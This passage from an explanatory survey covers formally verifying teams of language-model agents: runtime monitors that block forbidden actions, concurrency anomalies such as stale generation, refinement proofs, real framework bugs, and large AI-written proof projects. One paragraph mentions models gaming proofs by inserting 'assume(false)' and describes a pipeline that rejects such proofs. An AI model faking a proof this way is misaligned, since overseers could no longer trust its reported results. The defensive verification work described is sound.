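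Dantas and colleagues judge runtime monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. In one study they describe, a monitor called Agent-C made GPT-5 replace each forbidden action with a permitted one. The share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Blocking forbidden actions without replacing them can be of little use. In another study, of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

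Monitors can also check the messages between agents. Two widely used standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents delegate work to each other and negotiate. Both specify how messages travel, but neither ensures that a negotiation ends well. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, add a layer that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before delivering it. They chose this over model checking because it is practical in a live system, but they accept that it proves nothing about runs that haven't happened.

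In tests with 30 trials per condition, two models always reached agreement when they had to follow a structured protocol. Without the protocol, they agreed in about 97% and 93% of trials, only one or two fewer agreements out of 30. The message checks made the outcomes more consistent.

A second experiment shows the risk of assuming in a proof that nodes will act sensibly. The agents bid in an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model did this in every trial and the other in only 3.3%, although its bids were close and the auctions still had efficient results. The theorem about the best strategy is correct, but a language model may not follow that strategy. A proof that allows any bid doesn't need to assume that it will.

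Checking each message individually can't rule out deadlock. In the example with two locks, every request was permitted when the agent made it, but the requests together caused a deadlock.

### What happens with more agents

State-space explosion also affects teams of language models. In one family of tasks from Xia and colleagues, developer agents shared a set of code modules. The system had 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five, and about 2.1 million with seven, so each extra agent multiplied the number by about eight. The search took 57 seconds for seven agents, and at the same speed it would take about eight hours for ten. A team of a hundred, which some products already offer, would have about 10⁹⁰ states.

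Dantas and colleagues point out that the time to check a CTL property of a single agent grows polynomially with the number of states, but the problem for several agents that run at once is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models.

Questions about what a group of agents can achieve are harder still. With ATL, checking takes polynomial time if every agent sees the full state, but it is undecidable if agents have incomplete information and can remember everything they have observed. According to the survey, incomplete information is the realistic case for language models, since they can't see each other's reasoning. The basic safety question in TraceFix is whether the protocol stays safe whatever the agents choose. The undecidability result doesn't affect that question, because answering it doesn't require finding a strategy for any agent.

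The survey found no general framework for verifying a system of agents by verifying its parts. Of the 38 studies it reviewed, only two verified systems of several agents, and both turned the whole system into a single sequential model. The survey proposes session types and contracts between agents as possible approaches.

The 38 studies include neither TraceFix nor ZipperGen, which both model agents that act at the same time. ZipperGen is closer to the kind of method sought in the survey, because its programs can become parts of larger ones and its proof doesn't require a search of joint states. But it guarantees this only for agents that interact through messages. TraceFix still has to search all the joint states of agents that also share locks.

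## Can the software that connects the nodes be proved correct?

Teams of language models share data through memory stores, take turns using locks, pass work along in queues and sometimes settle on a value through agreement protocols. This software consists of ordinary programs with definite rules, so engineers can prove it correct even though nobody can do the same for the models. Proving running code correct is harder than proving the designs that the previous section mostly dealt with, because code contains many details that a design leaves out. Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI systems now write most of them.

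### Acting on a date that has changed

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, illustrates an error called stale generation with an invented example in which a team of agents books a trip. The flight agent reads the date, 14 June, from shared memory and spends several seconds writing a reservation request. Meanwhile, another agent, acting for the user, changes the date to 21 June. The flight agent then books 14 June, which is wrong even though every component worked as designed.

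It is the stale read from the first section with a precise definition. Each operation by an agent has three phases. The agent reads some values from shared memory, the model generates a decision, and the software writes the results to memory all at once. Operation A suffers from stale generation if another agent's operation B writes to something that A has read, and:

A reads < B writes < A writes

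B must also write a different value from the one A read.

The two senders can have the same problem. Suppose they keep their rates in shared memory and both start at 3. Each reads the other's 3 and decides on 7. The first writes its 7, then the second writes its 7, and the total is 14. A lock that covers only the writing doesn't help, because the two writes already happened one after the other. Having each sender read both rates at the same instant doesn't help either, because the values were correct when they were read. A model checker confirmed this for Khan's general model.

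Two methods do work. With locking, an agent locks everything it reads and keeps the locks until it has written, so the second sender has to wait. With validation, no agent waits, but the software rejects a write if anything the agent read has since changed. The second sender then reads the 7, chooses 3, and the total is 10. Database engineers call the full version of validation serializable snapshot isolation.

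Validation is the better choice for the trip. Locking would make the user's change wait until the agent had booked the flight for 14 June, and somebody would then have to notice that the flight didn't match the new date. But the software has to run its check before the booking request leaves the system, because rejecting a write to shared memory wouldn't cancel a flight that was already booked.

### Five levels of protection

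Khan formalised four anomalies, including stale generation, and arranged the protection against them in levels. Level 0 prevents none of them, and each higher level prevents one more:

| Level | Anomaly it adds | Example | How the software prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stale generation | An agent books 14 June after the date has changed | Lock what the agent reads, or reject its write if those values have changed |
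| 2 | Causal cascade | A supervisor withdraws a plan, but work based on it remains | Record which earlier writes each operation relied on, and cancel the dependent work too |
| 3 | Tool-effect reordering | An agent asks for a new database and then for live traffic, but the traffic starts first | Hold back each effect until all earlier ones have finished |
| 4 | Phantom tool | Someone removes a tool while an agent is planning to use it | Check that the tool is unchanged before committing, or use a saved version of it |

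The order is partly a matter of taste, since four anomalies can be ordered in 24 ways. A team that uses no outside tools would have little use for levels 3 and 4.

For each anomaly, a model checker found a counterexample with at most two agents. These counterexamples also apply to larger teams, because the extra agents can stay idle. But if a search with two agents finds no violation, three agents may still cause one. Khan therefore needed proofs to show that a level prevents its anomalies.

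### Linking the proof to the code

The proofs use Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust, which checked 274 separate statements. Some of these are about detectors, programs that search the record of a run for anomalies. The detector for stale generation reports this anomaly exactly when the record contains it. The detector for causal cascades never misses one, but it can raise false alarms if the record doesn't show which operations relied on which others.

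Other proofs concern the runtimes, the programs that control access to shared memory. Khan first proved that an abstract model of each runtime never reaches a state with the anomaly, then used refinement to link the level 1 models to the Rust code.

The two senders show how refinement works. The abstract model has only one kind of step, in which one sender sets its rate to 10 minus the other's current rate. If the total starts at 10 or less, it never exceeds 10. The real program has smaller steps: it reads, drafts a new rate, checks whether the other rate has changed, and writes. A function α turns each state c of the program into a state of the model, by keeping the two rates and ignoring everything else. The program refines the model if every step from c to c′ satisfies one of these conditions:

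- α(c′) = α(c), so the rates stay the same, or
- the model allows a step from α(c) to α(c′).

Reading, drafting and rejecting a write all satisfy the first condition. An accepted write satisfies the second, because the check has just confirmed that the other rate is still the one the sender read. Every run of the program therefore matches a run of the model, and the total stays within 10. If a programmer removes the check, the proof fails, because the second sender can then take the system from (7,3) to (7,7), which is not a step in the model.

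Khan did this for locking and for two kinds of validation. The weaker kind skips the check when an operation writes nothing, and 3% of sessions in one workload still had a stale read. In those sessions, an agent read an old version of a support ticket and passed its decision on without writing to shared memory. For the check itself, the link between the proof and the running code is even closer than refinement, because the program calls the verified function itself.

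The proofs rely on Verus and its standard library, on two small assumptions about how text identifiers map to numbers, and on Rust's lock working as its documentation describes. They don't show that agents ever finish their work.

### Does a model's randomness matter?

Khan's framework assumes that a model always produces the same output from the same input. Language models usually don't, although some workflow systems achieve the same effect by recording each output and replaying it after a crash.

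The safety proofs allow an agent to write anything, so they don't need the assumption that its outputs are repeatable. That assumption matters when checking whether an old value changed what the agent did. If outputs are repeatable, one rerun with the new value is enough. If they vary, it takes many reruns to estimate how often the decision would change, because a decision that stays the same in one rerun may change in the next.

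Whether a stale read changes an agent's output depends on the agent's job. In one test, Khan took agents that had read a value before it was written and reran them with the value filled in. A reviewer reached a different judgement in all 43 cases, an engineer in 18 of 33, and an editor that didn't need the old text to write a definition in none of 100. Software that rejects every write based on a stale read would therefore sometimes make an agent redo work that was fine.

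The levels have had different amounts of testing with real models. Levels 0 and 1 ran live with agents based on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For level 2, Khan replayed 600 sessions from three smaller models through the runtime. In 120 of them, a supervisor agent had withdrawn a plan that another agent had already acted on. The dependent work remained in all 120 without protection and in none with level 2. The runtimes for levels 3 and 4 have not run with live agents, but on artificial schedules they prevented the anomaly in all 1,000 cases.

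### Bugs in released software

These anomalies also occur in real applications. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, users could see a to-do list while the agents worked, but it disappeared when the run ended. One step in the workflow had sent an update with an empty to-do field, and the shared memory kept only the last update it received. This fault is called a lost update. It is more basic than stale generation and can happen even when the agents never read old values.

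The repair is a reducer, a rule for merging updates instead of replacing the old value. Khan modelled the shared memory of LangGraph, the framework deer-flow runs on, and proved that with an additive reducer the final value is the initial value followed by every contribution, so no update is lost. The proof covers that small model, not deer-flow as a whole. In deer-flow, the repair then clashed with another component that had declared the same to-do list with an incompatible type, and removing the repair brought the bug back. The components must all use the same rule, which a proof about the reducer alone doesn't ensure.

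In Letta, another agent system, four agents added steps to one shared plan at the same time, and 18 of 24 additions disappeared.

LangGraph can also produce effects in the wrong order, because it runs all the tool calls from one turn at the same time. Khan asked models to create a database, fill it and then switch on live traffic, using simulated tools with different delays. GPT-4o mini issued several calls together in all 30 turns, and their effects came out of order in 22. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time, so its effects stayed in order. The transcript always listed the results in the intended order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the error. When software ran the calls one by one, as level 3 requires, the effects stayed in order in all 33 turns with several calls.

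It is unclear how common these anomalies are in ordinary use. Khan also searched 600 published records of agent runs and found no stale generation, but few of those runs had agents that read and wrote shared data.

### What protection costs

Validation added few tokens (the units of text that models process) in Khan's tests, even though a rejected write wastes everything the model generated for it. It used about 8% more tokens on one workload and had no clear effect on the others. That test rejected 5% of writes at random, so the 8% figure depends on that assumed rate. In a separate test, the percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the rejection rate. If the software rejects a tenth of all writes, the team uses about 11% more tokens, and if it rejects half, about 54% more.

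Locking added almost no cost on two workloads. On the third, where three agents handled support tickets in sequence, it raised the cost to 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of these low figures are misleading. In an earlier run of the workload in which an editor and a reviewer share a document, both methods discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session. Discarding it prevents stale generation but leaves the document without a review. A team that needs the review has to run the reviewer again.

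### When AI writes the proofs

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because mistakes do no harm. A small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. The blockchain developer Category reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that in July 2025 it spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. It now estimates that AI agents would cut this to less than one person-week.

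Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest project so far, a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had fuzz tests, which feed it random inputs to try to make it crash. The researchers turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each of 239 test programs exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

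The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The proofs are about machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler or a separate model of each library, but the proofs do need a model of the processor and operating system. Anthropic used RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for a complete x86 program, from launch to exit. The proof assumes one particular processor and no interference from outside the process, and it allows the program to crash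 while starting up.

Google DeepMind applied a similar method to communication between nodes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves secrecy and authentication properties of the Signal messaging protocol for the unmodified machine code of its reference implementation. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

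In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) worked on designs instead of code. They translated existing TLA+ specifications into Verus, and language models then proved 3,094 properties at a cost of about $2 each. Some of these are liveness properties, which were harder to prove than safety properties for most of the models tested. The researchers also had a language model do the translation. The prover succeeded on 492 of 500 properties translated this way, but they had chosen properties it had already proved in the other translation, so this success rate is inflated.

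A model may finish a proof by cheating, for instance by inserting "assume(false)", from which anything follows. The pipeline therefore rejects any proof that adds such an assumption or changes the problem. A second model reviews the work, and neither model can accept a proof by itself. The project does not yet link any of the designs to running code, and nothing guarantees that the translations are faithful.

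The agreement protocol Raft, which keeps copies of data identical on several machines, is closer to what a team of agents would rely on. Raft has had a proof for years, but real implementations add features and shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) examines two widely used implementations, from etcd and HashiCorp. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models based on the code of each, and people chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties.

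The final proofs show that each term of office has at most one leader, that later leaders keep every entry the group has committed, and that no two machines apply different entries at the same position. They apply to the designs as they stood after the company fixed the bugs it found during the work.

### Is the proof about the real program?

Tolmach and Klaus object that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They describe how an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, which produced 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions. The bugs were real, but finding them doesn't prove the rest of the code correct. In another case, an AI-written description of the coordination service ZooKeeper kept every vote a node had ever cast, while the real code overwrites old votes.

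Refinement answers half of this objection, because it covers every run of the program. But the program must either have a trustworthy translation into the verifier's logic or be written in a language the verifier supports. As Strelbytska and colleagues note, the earlier projects IronFleet and Verdi achieved refinement for whole distributed systems, but developers had to write each system inside the verification framework. That approach doesn't help verify the millions of lines of code that already exist.

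Trace validation works with existing code. Engineers run the program, record its steps, and check whether the model allows that sequence. If the senders' log contains (7,3) followed by (7,7), either the code or the model is wrong. The same check should expose the error in the ZooKeeper model as soon as a node changes its vote in a test. Antithesis alternated between proof attempts and testing until the proof was complete and every test run matched the model.

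Trace validation covers only the recorded runs. If a mismatch appears in one run out of 10,000, a thousand independent runs will miss it about 90% of the time. The two Raft proofs are complete for the models, but the evidence that the models match the code comes from testing. Testing is still much better than leaving the models unchecked, and it can focus on rare schedules and failures.

The proofs about machine code avoid this gap, but Antithesis points out that both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cover only single-threaded code, which does one thing at a time. They therefore don't cover stale generation, which happens only when two agents' operations overlap. Khan's proofs cover several agents, but only for a small runtime written for the purpose, and they assume that the underlying lock works correctly. Antithesis considers direct proofs about the code of production distributed systems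 infeasible for now.

Neither refinement nor trace validation can detect a specification that states the wrong requirement. In one of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the formal version of the claim can be proved. A proof checker would accept the proof, and only someone who read the formal statement would notice the error.
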